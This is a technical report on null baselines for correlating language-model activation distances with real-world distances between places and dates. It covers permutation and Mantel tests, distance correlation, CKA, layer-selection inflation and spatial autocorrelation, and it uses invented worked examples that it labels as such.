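# Null baselines for correlations between distances in language model activations and distances in the world

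## Comparing distances inside a network with distances in the world

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or upcoming words in text. While it processes a word such as *Tokyo*, it computes long lists of numbers, which anyone with the model's weights can record. Researchers have compared these lists for many places and found that places close together on the globe tend to have similar lists. They have found much the same for dates. Some take this as evidence of an internal map or timeline. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) concluded that Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, has "basic ingredients of a world model".

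A correlation of 0.6 is little evidence for such a reading if a system with no map would also reach 0.6. To interpret the correlation, one needs to know what value to expect without a map, and that depends on how the comparison works.

### From a name to a vector

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. BERT, an early language model from Google, receives the name of the Bavarian city Ingolstadt as three tokens, *ing*, *ols* and *tadt* (Srinivasagan and Georges, 2026, *Location-Aware Language Models via Secondary Embeddings*). The model looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, partly by mixing in information from the other tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is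 called an activation. In Llama-2, an activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model.

Getting one activation per city therefore requires choosing a token and a layer. Gurnee and Tegmark kept the vector at the last token of the name, for every layer. This is sensible in a model that processes text from left to right, because only the last token can draw on the whole name. It is a poor choice before the first layer, where the vector usually represents only the end of the name. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models, splits 97% of names into several tokens. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, placed each city in a phrase about its latitude and longitude and averaged the vectors of all the tokens. The surrounding text can matter too. Gurnee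 and Tegmark saw little change when they asked for the location explicitly, but location was harder to recover when they put ten random tokens before the name.

### Two matrices and one number

A set of *n* items has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 75 countries in *The Culture Within* (2026) form 2,775 pairs. Each pair has two distances, one inside the network and one in the world.

Inside the network, the usual choices are the Euclidean distance between the activations **u** and **v**, which is the length of **u** − **v**, and the cosine distance, 1 − **u**·**v** / (|**u**| |**v**|), which depends only on the angle between them. Out in the world, the distance between two cities is the great-circle distance, the shortest route over the earth's surface. The haversine formula gives it from latitudes φ and longitudes λ, with *r* the earth's radius:

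*d* = 2*r* · arcsin √( sin²((φ₁ − φ₂)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₁ − λ₂)/2) )

The distance between two dates is normally the number of years between them, but choosing this measure already involves an assumption about what the network might represent. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) compares activation distances for numbers with plain differences and with differences of logarithms, under which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200.

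Each set of distances forms a distance matrix, a square table with one row and one column per item. The diagonal is all zeros and the entries below it repeat those above, so the investigator keeps only the entries above the diagonal, writes them out as two lists in the same order, and correlates the lists. Pearson's coefficient reaches 1 when the paired distances fall on a rising straight line. Spearman's applies the same formula to ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever one distance always rises with the other, even along a curve. This report calls the result, which lies between −1 and 1, the "distance correlation".

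Srinivasagan and Georges used this method with place names from German train timetables. The standard BERT model gave a Pearson correlation of 0.32 using Euclidean distances and 0.31 using cosine. The gap was wider for a larger BERT that they trained further on text containing coordinates, which gave 0.55 and 0.42.

For each country, Chen and colleagues computed Kendall's coefficient, another rank correlation, between its distances to the other countries in the two matrices. The averages over countries were 0.20 to 0.21. They describe the correlation as high in their introduction but call the findings "not highly robust or conclusive" in their results section. Without a reference value, it is hard to say which description fits.

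A low correlation can mislead as well. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) extracted vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The years lay along a curve that bends through several dimensions, and position along the curve matched calendar order with a Spearman correlation above 0.99. Straight-line distances cut across the bends, so their theory ties cosine similarity directly to real distance only for items that are close together.

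### A worked example with five cities

The real distances below are calculated from coordinates that Chen and colleagues list for five cities. The activation distances are invented to imitate a network trained on a lot of news, in which London and New York often appear in the same stories.

| Pair | Real distance (km) | Invented cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo–Shanghai | 1,761 | 0.26 |
| London–New York | 5,566 | 0.21 |
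| New York–São Paulo | 7,681 | 0.42 |
| London–Shanghai | 9,202 | 0.38 |
| London–São Paulo | 9,497 | 0.45 |
| London–Tokyo | 9,559 | 0.34 |
| New York–Tokyo | 10,854 | 0.31 |
| New York–Shanghai | 11,869 | 0.40 |
| Tokyo–São Paulo | 18,534 | 0.48 |
| Shanghai–São Paulo | 18,568 | 0.47 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.77 and the Spearman correlation is 0.67. Pearson's is higher because it depends most on the extreme distances, which agree across the columns. The rankings agree less in the middle of the table, where New York–Tokyo is the seventh shortest distance on the globe but the third shortest in the invented network.

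A much cruder system could sort the cities into three groups: London and New York as English-speaking, Tokyo and Shanghai as East Asian, and São Paulo alone. Two cities in the same group are at distance 0, and two cities in different groups are at distance 1. London is then as far from São Paulo as Tokyo is, so the system has nothing like a map. Yet its distances have a Pearson correlation of 0.67 with the real ones. Their Spearman correlation, with tied ranks averaged, is 0.70, slightly higher than the invented network's. Five cities are far too few to support conclusions about a real model, but a crude grouping can also produce correlations like these with thousands of cities.

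### Representational similarity analysis, and a namesake

Neuroscientists call this procedure representational similarity analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) because no one knows which unit of a computer model corresponds to which point in a brain scan. Without that correspondence, one cannot compare the two patterns of activity directly, but one can still compare the distances between patterns within each system. Cowley, Lau and colleagues, in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026), trace the underlying idea to the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who argued in 1970 that the mental representation of a square need not itself be square. It only has to stand in the right relations to other representations, such as being nearer to that of a rectangle than to that of something unrelated.

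Statisticians use "distance correlation" to mean a different quantity, written dCor here. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced it. Its calculation also starts from two distance matrices, with entries *a*ₖₗ and *b*ₖₗ, but centres them first. Subtracting the row mean and column mean from each entry, then adding back the mean of the whole matrix, gives *A*ₖₗ and *B*ₖₗ. The squared distance covariance is the average of the products *A*ₖₗ*B*ₖₗ over all *n*² entries. Dividing it by √(average of *A*ₖₗ² × average of *B*ₖₗ²) and taking the square root of the result gives dCor.

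dCor runs from 0 to 1, and its population value is 0 only if the two variables are independent. A plain correlation of distances has no such guarantee. *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013) puts the relation in one line:

dCov²(X, Y) = Cov(|X − X′|, |Y − Y′|) − 2 Cov(|X − X′|, |Y − Y″|)

Here (X′, Y′) and (X″, Y″) are further independent draws from the same population. The ordinary correlation of distances uses only the first covariance, which can be zero even when dCov² is positive. A published "distance correlation" of 0.5 could be either statistic, and values of the two are not comparable.

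### Probes and static word vectors

Much of the evidence about maps in language models comes from probes, which are simple models that learn to predict a property from activations. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression. With the activations as the rows of a matrix *A* and the true latitudes and longitudes in *Y*, they found the weights *W* that minimise ‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖², where the λ term keeps the weights small. They then predicted the coordinates of places not used in the fitting. The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the squared deviations from the mean. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the mean for every place scores 0.

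The probe is trained on thousands of true coordinates, so it can find the few directions that track latitude among several thousand dimensions, stretch them to fit, and discard everything else. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how this could mislead. Suppose the activations contained only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could weight each feature by its country's latitude, and would then place every town at the centre of the right country. It would score well, but the geometry would have come from the coordinates in the training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the general point that a probe's accuracy depends partly on what the probe itself can learn.

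A distance correlation has no fitted part. Rotating or mirroring the whole cloud of activations leaves every distance as it was, so no axis has to point north and no one has to find it. With those country features, Belgium would lie exactly as far from France as from Japan, and the correlation could pick up only the contrast between pairs within a country and pairs across a border. (The three-group system above is the same arrangement in miniature.)

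Comparing distances directly doesn't require fitting a probe, but it weights every direction in activation space by its spread. If information about location sits in a few directions, everything else the model encodes about a city can obscure it. A model can therefore have a high probe R² and a low distance correlation. Someone who tries thirty layers and two distance measures and reports the best result has also done some fitting, even without training a probe.

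Both measures work equally well on static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. GloVe, one of the sets Barenholtz used, has 300 numbers for each of 400,000 words and was trained on six billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire. A name of several words gets the average of their vectors. *Paris* has the same vector in a sentence about France as in one about Texas, because no network processes the sentence. Any correlation found with these vectors must therefore come from fixed word associations alone.

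### Two kinds of null baseline

A null baseline is the value a measure takes when a specified source of structure is absent, or when only a specified simpler source is present. People often conflate these two cases, but they are used to answer different questions.

To test whether a correlation exceeds chance, investigators shuffle the item labels many times and recompute the correlation each time; the Mantel test is the standard version. The shuffled values average zero for a plain distance correlation, but may not for variants of the method. Cowley and colleagues compared "moves", the differences between two vectors, such as the step from icy to boiling water and the step from 1 to 100 °C. With no fitted parameters, they found a Spearman correlation of 0.62 between the two domains. Their shuffled values averaged 0.31, because two moves that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever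 their labels. The observed correlation is still above chance, since only one shuffle in twenty exceeded 0.41, but measuring it from zero instead of 0.31 would double the apparent size of the effect.

The other question is whether the correlation is higher than a simpler kind of structure, such as country groups or shared vocabulary, would produce. Shuffling cannot answer this because it destroys those kinds of structure along with any map. The grouping used above gives the highest Pearson correlation of the fifteen ways to sort five cities into two pairs and a single, so no other such grouping would do better in a shuffle test, even though it contains no map.

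*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The harder cases it describes include effects that are large relative to chance but not relative to a network with random weights. A related worry arises for word meanings, because *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the match between human similarity judgements and model distances to concreteness, the degree to which a word names something tangible.

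The baselines in the following sections differ in what they leave in place:

- Shuffled labels preserve both sets of distances and break only the link between them.
- Smoothly varying properties, such as climate, make neighbouring places alike without encoding where any of them is.
- Similar names can pull places together through shared letters or tokens, as with towns in one language area.
- Word frequency separates famous places from obscure ones, and fame has a geography of its own.
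- Random projections pass the input features through a random matrix, with no learning at all.
- Untrained networks keep a model's architecture and tokenizer but have random weights.
- Word co-occurrence, as raw counts or as static word vectors, supplies what simple text statistics already contain about places and dates.

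## Shuffled labels: the permutation test and the Mantel test

If a network's vectors were unrelated to where cities are, swapping Tokyo's vector with São Paulo's should leave the distance correlation about the same. A permutation test randomly shuffles the vectors among the cities many times to find out how high the correlation gets by chance.

The version for distance matrices comes from the biostatistician Nathan Mantel, who wanted to know whether cancer cases that were close together in space were also close together in time. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, set out his 1967 procedure. With cities and activations it runs as follows:

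1. Compute the distance correlation *r* between the activation distances and the real distances.
2. Draw a random order of the *n* cities. Put both the rows and the columns of one matrix in that order, and leave the other matrix alone.
3. Compute the correlation again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are *m* shuffled correlations.
5. Count the shuffled correlations that are at least as high as *r*. If there are *b* of them, then *p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *m*).

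Mantel summed the products of the paired distances instead of computing a correlation. Both give the same *p*, because shuffling doesn't change the mean or spread of either matrix, so the sum and Pearson's *r* rank the shuffles in the same order.

The last step includes the 1s because the true order is itself one of the orders that chance could have produced. Many researchers leave them out and report *b*/*m*, which can be zero. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) calculated that with 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, using *b*/*m* gives a false positive 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a *p* of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect.

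A weak correlation can have a small *p*. *Global-scale phylogenetic linguistic inference from lexical resources* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.252 between geographic distance and a measure of vocabulary difference across 500 languages, with *p* = 0.001 from the Mantel test. That is the lowest value 999 shuffles can give, yet geographic distance accounts for only about 6% of the variance in vocabulary difference.

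### Five cities in all 120 orders

Five cities have only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so for the worked example there is no need to draw any at random. These are the highest Pearson correlations between the real distances and the invented activation distances:

| Order of the labels | Correlation |
|---|---|
| True order | 0.767 |
| London and New York swapped | 0.751 |
| Tokyo and Shanghai swapped | 0.749 |
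| Both pairs swapped | 0.749 |
| Best of the other 116 | 0.647 |

The 120 values have a standard deviation of 0.32. None of the 119 wrong orders reaches 0.767, so *p* = 1/120, or 0.0083. This is the lowest *p* possible with five cities. Three cities have only six orders, so the lowest possible *p* is 0.17.

The result is significant by the usual standard, but only narrowly. A network that swapped London and New York would have scored almost as well.

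The three-group system from the same example (London with New York, Tokyo with Shanghai, São Paulo alone) does worse on this test because of ties, not because it lacks a map. Swapping the two cities within a pair leaves its distances unchanged, and so does exchanging one pair for the other. Eight of the 120 orders therefore tie for the highest correlation, and *p* is 8/120, or 0.067. With more cities, such ties stop mattering, and a crude grouping passes easily.

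### Why 1,225 pairs are not 1,225 observations

Fifty cities form 1,225 pairs. With 1,225 independent observations and a true correlation of zero, the textbook standard error is 1/√1,224, or 0.029. A correlation of 0.06 between the two sets of distances would then be more than two standard errors from zero, and many researchers would call it significant.

But the pairs are not independent. Suppose one city's name is rare in the training data, and its vector happens to be far from all the others. All 49 distances involving that city are then large. If the city is also geographically remote, as Auckland is, all 49 pairs raise the correlation, so a single coincidence is counted 49 times.

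The size of the effect has an exact formula. For each matrix, approximate every distance by a constant plus one number for each of the two cities, which stands for how remote that city is from the rest. Let *f* be the share of the variance in the distances that this approximation accounts for, with *f*₁ for the activations and *f*₂ for the globe. Over all possible orders of the labels, the variance of *r* is

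Var(*r*) = *f*₁*f*₂ / (*n* − 1) + (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) / (*n*(*n* − 3)/2)

The first denominator is close to the number of cities, and the second is close to the number of pairs. If remoteness explained everything in both matrices, 50 cities would count as 50 observations and the standard deviation would be 0.14. In the five-city example, the shares explained by remoteness are 0.69 for the invented network and 0.35 for the globe. With shares of one half each, 50 cities give a standard deviation of 0.073, so a correlation of 0.06 could easily arise by chance.

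This is also why the test shuffles cities rather than pairs. Shuffling the 1,225 distances individually would treat them as independent and bring back the standard deviation of 0.029. It would also produce tables that no set of places could have. In the five-city example, a shuffle could leave Tokyo 1,761 km from Shanghai and 18,534 km from São Paulo but put Shanghai 5,566 km from São Paulo. The route from Tokyo to São Paulo through Shanghai would then be less than half as long as the direct one. Moving whole rows and columns together changes only which name goes with which place, so every shuffled table is still a possible table of distances.

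Neuroscientists shuffle items the same way. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* compared distances between patterns of neural activity with distances between locations on a screen, and shuffled the location labels 1,000 times to get a null distribution.

### The average over all orders is zero

Across all the orders, every distance in the shuffled matrix is assigned to every pair of cities equally often, so each pair's average is the mean distance in the matrix. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so the average covariance is zero. Shuffling only rearranges the entries, so the denominator of *r* is the same for every order, and the average *r* is exactly zero.

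This holds for any number of cities, any network width and any pattern of remoteness, and for Spearman's coefficient too. Shuffling the labels therefore measures how far *r* strays from zero by chance, but it never gives a positive expected value for an uninformative network. A baseline of 0.3 or 0.5 for a plain distance correlation has to come from some other source of structure.

The argument holds only if the diagonal is left out. The zeros on the diagonal stay in place however the cities are reordered, so software that correlates the complete tables counts them as agreement every time. In the five-city example, this would raise the average correlation over the 120 orders from 0 to 0.61. With 50 cities whose distances had the same relative spread, the average would be 0.15.

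### Measures with a positive floor

Some related measures do have a null baseline above zero, including dCor, the statistic of Székely and colleagues. Székely and Rizzo proved in 2013 that for two independent random vectors with independent, identically distributed components, the uncorrected sample dCor goes to 1 as both dimensions grow and the sample size stays fixed. *Asymptotic Distributions of High-Dimensional Distance Correlation Inference* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2019) restates this result.

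The diagonal is the cause here too. In a space of very many dimensions, independent random points all lie at nearly the same distance from one another, so their distance matrix is nearly constant except for the zeros on the diagonal. Any other set of such points gives nearly the same matrix up to scale. Uncorrected dCor uses all *n*² entries, including the diagonal, so it is close to 1 even for two unrelated sets of random points.

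Places and dates have only one or two dimensions, so the floor for them is lower, but still above zero. In the extreme case of a network whose activations are all equally far apart, and so carry no information about time, the uncorrected dCor is about 0.48 for 50 evenly spaced years and about 0.22 for 1,000. The population value has the opposite problem, since it is close to 0 whenever one vector has few dimensions and the other has many, according to *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation and its Applications to Time Series* (2017).

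The corrected version changes both the centring and the sum. From each distance *a*ₖₗ it subtracts the sum of row *k* and the sum of column *l*, each divided by *n* − 2, and adds back the total of the matrix divided by (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2). Calling the results *A*\*ₖₗ, and *B*\*ₖₗ for the other matrix, the corrected covariance is

*V*\* = Σ *A*\*ₖₗ*B*\*ₖₗ / (*n*(*n* − 3)), summed over *k* ≠ *l*

Dividing *V*\* by the square root of the product of the two corresponding variances gives an estimate of dCor² that can be negative. The new centring removes exactly the remoteness term from the variance formula above. The estimate is an ordinary correlation between the off-diagonal distances left after centring, so its average over all orders is again zero.

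Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular way to compare two networks. Let *X* and *Y* hold the two networks' activations for the same *n* inputs, one row per input, with the mean of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1. For two networks of width *d* that output pure noise, it comes to roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). A width eight times the number of inputs gives about 0.89, with nothing in common between the networks.

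### Calibrated scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed a correction that works for any such measure. They shuffle the correspondence between the two sets of items *K* times, pool the shuffled scores with the observed one, and find the value τ that marks off the top 5%. The calibrated score is

*s*_cal = max( (*s*_obs − τ) / (*s*_max − τ), 0 )

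where *s*_max is the highest value the measure can take, usually 1. A perfect match still scores 1, and anything that shuffling often produces scores 0. The correlation of 0.62 between "moves" that Cowley and colleagues found, with its 5% threshold of 0.41, becomes (0.62 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.36.

A plain distance correlation needs this calibration less. By the argument above, the off-diagonal correlation has no floor that rises with width, so calibrating it only subtracts an allowance for chance. Gröger and colleagues class representational similarity analysis with the "geometric" measures, which they write do have such a floor, but the example they name is Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one cloud of points can be rotated onto another.

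The hypothesis in their title is that as networks grow more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. Gröger and colleagues tested it on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with their captions. They correlated the similarity of each pair with the ability of its language model. For linear CKA, the correlation was 0.86 with raw scores and 0.45 with calibrated ones. For Procrustes distance, it dropped from 0.89 to 0.39. Much of the apparent convergence came from larger models being wider and having more layers to choose from.

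The trend held for one kind of measure, mutual nearest neighbours, which is the fraction of an item's *k* closest neighbours that are the same in both networks. Its expected value under shuffling is *k*/(*n* − 1) regardless of the networks' width, or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 items. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. The paper concluded that networks come to agree on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

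*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calibration but disputes that the agreement is only local. It links all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of connections and counts the links that two networks share. This overlap also rises with ability, although the links span the whole data set. The agreement weakens when the lengths of the shared links must match too. Both studies compare networks with each other and not with the globe, but they give a reason to check a supposed map for correct neighbours as well as correct distances, since a network could get the neighbours right and do poorly on the distances.

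### Choosing the best layer

Measuring distance in two ways at each of a model's 30 layers gives 60 correlations, and papers often report the highest. If the 60 were independent and the activations contained no information about location, the chance that at least one would pass a test at the 0.05 level would be 95%. The highest would be about 2.3 standard deviations above zero on average, which is a correlation of 0.17 for 50 cities, using the standard deviation of 0.073 found above.

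Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is hard to say by how much. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum exceeds the average by at most a multiple of √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of candidates. Going from 60 candidates to 600 therefore raises this limit by only a quarter.

The remedy is to repeat the choice inside the test:

1. Compute the correlation for every layer and distance measure, and keep the highest.
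2. Shuffle the cities once, and apply that same order to every layer.
3. Compute all 60 correlations again, and keep the highest of these, whichever layer it comes from.
4. Repeat, and compare the observed maximum with the shuffled maxima, using the same formula for *p*.

Using the same shuffled order for every layer preserves the similarities between layers, so there is no need to estimate how many independent tests the 60 tests are equivalent to. Statisticians have used this method since the early 1990s.

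Calibrating each layer separately and then picking the best still inflates the score. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found that scores produced this way rose with the number of layers, while calibrating the maximum across layers kept them level. The same problem arises with any other choice made after seeing the results, such as the wording of the prompt or which token to read. An investigator who tried several options and kept the best has to repeat that selection for each shuffle.

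### Ten cities in Croatia and Serbia

Hofmann, Glavaš and colleagues (2022), in *Geographic Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models*, report a distance correlation from very few items. They further trained BERTić, a model for Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian, on 80,000 tweets tagged with their locations. The model was trained to fill in hidden words and to predict the tweet's longitude and latitude from the vectors of those words. They trained a control model on the same tweets, but only to fill in hidden words.

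They then took the five largest cities in Croatia and the five largest in Serbia, averaged the vectors for each city's name over its occurrences in the tweets, and correlated the cosine distances between these averages with the geographic distances between the cities.

| Training on the tweets | After 5 epochs | After all 25 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden words only | 0.124 | 0.577 |
| Hidden words and location | 0.845 | 0.881 |

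The value 0.577 comes from the control model, which was trained on the same tweets for the same number of epochs (passes through the tweets) but without any coordinates. It is not the value before training.

Hofmann and colleagues give no *p* for these correlations, but we can estimate it well from the variance formula. For the distances between these ten cities, *f* is 0.23, which gives a standard deviation between 0.15 and 0.16, whatever the activations look like. A correlation of 0.124 could therefore easily arise by chance. The control model's correlation of 0.577 is more than 3.5 standard deviations above zero and would very probably pass a permutation test, and 0.881 would pass easily. Ten cities can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways, so the smallest possible *p* is low enough not to prevent a significant result.

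The test would therefore give useful evidence that training on tweets without coordinates was enough to relate the city vectors to location. The other model was trained to predict location, so its vectors were already likely to show such a relation.

Showing that 0.881 is reliably higher than 0.577 would take more cities or repeated training runs, because a permutation test of each correlation does not test the difference between the two models. It also would not show what kind of relation the control model had learned. Suppose a system encodes only which country each city is in, and puts cities at distance 0 within a country and 1 across the border. Its correlation with the real distances, calculated from the cities' coordinates, is 0.67, which is higher than the control model's. It also passes the permutation test. Of the 126 ways to split ten cities into two groups of five, the true split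 gives the highest correlation, so *p* is 1/126, or 0.008.

The 0.881 does exceed what the two-country system reaches, which is more informative than any *p*-value from shuffled labels.

### What the test rejects

Guillot and Rousset point out that Mantel never stated his null hypothesis explicitly. For cities and activations, it is that any city could equally well have had any other city's vector. This is false if the activations encode almost any geographic information, or just which language people speak in a city or which cities appear in the same news stories. A small *p* shows only that the activations are related to location somehow, and even that conclusion can be wrong when the test compares two properties that both vary smoothly over space.

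A large *p* does not show that activations are independent of location, because they could depend on location in a way that leaves the distance correlation near zero. *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation* (2016) repeats a warning from ecologists that the Mantel test tests for correlation between distances, not for independence between the underlying variables.

Restricted shuffles can test a narrower question. Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantees assume interchangeable items, and that grouped data need shuffles that keep the groups intact. For the ten cities, this would mean shuffling the Croatian and Serbian names separately, which allows 120 × 120 = 14,400 orders. All of them preserve the contrast between the two countries, so the shuffled correlations would no longer average zero. A model whose correlation exceeded them would have to encode something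 about where cities lie within their countries.

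## Spatial autocorrelation: what smoothly varying properties produce

Two towns 20 km apart usually get about the same amount of rain, and their residents usually speak the same language and earn similar wages. This tendency of nearby places to have similar values of a property is called spatial autocorrelation. For example, *Phonological distances for linguistic typology and the origin of Indo-European languages* (2026) notes that earlier studies consistently found neighbouring languages to be more alike.

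A language model could learn many such properties from text. Barenholtz points out that descriptions of neighbouring places share words for language, culture and weather. Wealth may be another such property. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3 8B for US counties. The probes estimated unemployment and other economic statistics for counties in states left out of the training data, often more accurately than the model's written answers. So neighbouring cities could have similar activations just because they have similar weather or wages, even if the model had no representation of where they are.

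The usual measure of spatial autocorrelation is Moran's *I*, which compares each place with its neighbours:

*I* = (*n* / Σ*w*ₖₗ) · Σ*w*ₖₗ(*x*ₖ − *x̄*)(*x*ₗ − *x̄*) / Σ(*x*ₖ − *x̄*)²

Here *x*ₖ is the value at place *k*, *x̄* is the mean, and *w*ₖₗ is 1 if *k* and *l* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Without autocorrelation, *I* averages −1/(*n* − 1), which is close to zero when *n* is large. *Geospatial mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025) applies spatial autocorrelation to language models' activations for place names.

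### Six towns that differ only in rainfall

These six invented towns lie along a straight road:

| Town | Position (km) | Rainfall (mm a year) | Average income (thousand euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,200 | 40 |
| B | 100 | 1,000 | 37 |
| C | 200 | 900 | 36 |
| D | 300 | 600 | 31 |
| E | 400 | 400 | 30 |
| F | 500 | 600 | 28 |

Suppose a network's vector for each town contains a single number, the town's rainfall. The distance between two vectors is then the difference in rainfall. Towns D and F are 200 km apart but have the same rainfall, so their vectors are identical.

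The six towns form 15 pairs. In units of 100 km and 100 mm, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 23.3 for the road distances and 67.3 for the rainfall differences, and the products of the deviations add up to 28.7. The distance correlation is therefore 28.7 / √(23.3 × 67.3), or 0.72. Of the 720 possible orders of the towns, 16 (counting the true one) give a correlation at least this high, so the vectors pass the permutation test (*p* = 0.022) even though they contain no positions.

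A network with more properties could score higher still. Suppose it has many independent properties, each with a correlation of 0.7 between adjacent towns, 0.7² between towns two apart, and so on. Averaged over these properties, the squared difference between towns *k* steps apart approaches 2(1 − 0.7ᵏ) times the variance, which depends only on *k*. The Pearson correlation with road distance then approaches 0.97, and the Spearman correlation approaches 1. Someone could work out the order of the towns from such vectors, so they would contain information about position. But that information would be a by-product of many separate facts about the towns, which is a weaker claim than most people mean when they say a network has a map.

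### Comparing a property with distance, or with another property

Ecologists have argued for years about whether the Mantel test is valid for autocorrelated data. Much depends on what the two matrices contain.

If one of the two matrices in a Mantel test holds geographic distances, the null hypothesis is that the activations do not vary with location, and shuffling gives the right comparison. Guillot and Rousset accept the test for this purpose, provided the property's statistical behavior is the same across the whole area. Borcard and Legendre (2012), in *Is the Mantel correlogram powerful enough to be useful in ecological analysis?*, found correct false-positive rates when they used Mantel statistics to look for spatial structure. They also show that, for squared differences in a single property, testing against a matrix built from the distances between sites is equivalent to a permutation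 test of Geary's *c*, an index of spatial autocorrelation.

A significant correlation with geographic distance is evidence of spatial autocorrelation, but rainfall, language, wealth or country membership would be enough to produce the correlation.

The test becomes unreliable when both matrices describe properties that vary smoothly over space. The network above represents only rainfall, but suppose a researcher tests whether it represents income by correlating its distances with differences in income. The correlation is 0.83, higher than with road distance, and only 10 of the 720 orders give one at least as high (*p* = 0.014). The researcher would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network represents income.

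Shuffling gives a misleading baseline here because it scatters the rainfall values along the road, so each shuffled correlation compares a jumbled property with a smooth one. The researcher needs a baseline for two unrelated smooth properties. Towns close together tend to differ little in either property, so the two sets of differences tend to rise together even if neither property affects the other. The average correlation between unrelated smooth properties is therefore above zero, whereas the average over shuffled labels is exactly zero.

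Language model researchers face this problem whenever they compare activations with something other than location, such as economic or cultural differences between countries, and when they compare two networks' activations for the same cities.

### False positives in simulations

Guillot and Rousset measured the effect by simulating pairs of independent properties at 50 or 200 sites scattered over a square one unit wide. They drew each property from a Gaussian random field, which assigns random values to the points of a map so that nearby values are similar. The covariance between values at two points a distance *h* apart was exp(−*h*/κ), so a larger κ makes the property smoother. At κ = 0.7, the correlation is 0.87 between sites a tenth of a unit apart and 0.24 at one unit apart.

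For each setting, they generated 200 data sets and ran the Mantel test with 10,000 shuffles on each. A test at the 5% level should give false positives in about 5% of the data sets, and it did when κ was 0. At κ = 0.7, the simple Mantel test and the partial version, which tries to control for distance, gave false positives in 25% to 40% of data sets with 50 sites and in up to 55% with 200 sites.

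Guillot and Rousset concede that κ = 0.7 may be unrealistically smooth, so they repeated the test with the real elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon. They simulated an unrelated property as smooth as the local prevalence of infection with the parasitic worm *Loa loa*. The partial Mantel test found a relationship in 27.5% of 200 simulations.

Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods*, varied the smoothness of the two properties separately, from 0 to 1 on the same scale (they write *k* for κ). The false positive rate stayed below 5% when only one property was autocorrelated. It rose significantly above 5% once both values of *k* exceeded about 0.2, and reached about 40% for the simple test and 30% for the partial test when both were 1.

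They also simulated two unrelated species, each with 12 populations in a row, over 100 generations. The Mantel test found a relationship between the species' genetic differences too often when animals in both species moved between neighbouring populations, but not when only one species did.

Adding more sites may not reduce the error rate. Guillot and Rousset's error rates rose with the number of sites, but Crabot, Clappe and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially-constrained permutation procedure*, found that the bias shrank as sites were added. The results probably differ because Guillot and Rousset fixed the distance over which values stay similar, while Crabot and colleagues linked each site to its neighbours, and those links get shorter as more sites fill the same area. Adding more towns to a study of one country resembles Guillot and Rousset's design, because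 the climate zones stay the same size.

Crabot and colleagues also found that the bias grew as the number of properties per site increased from one to five to ten. This suggests that the bias could be large for activations, which have thousands of values, though many of them may not vary over space.

### Why controlling for distance fails

The partial Mantel test tries to remove the effect of location. It fits a straight line to each matrix using geographic distance, and correlates what is left over. With *r*ₓᵧ for the correlation between the two properties' distances, and *r*ₓₛ and *r*ᵧₛ for their correlations with geographic distance, the partial correlation is

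*r*ₓᵧ·ₛ = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓₛ*r*ᵧₛ) / √((1 − *r*ₓₛ²)(1 − *r*ᵧₛ²))

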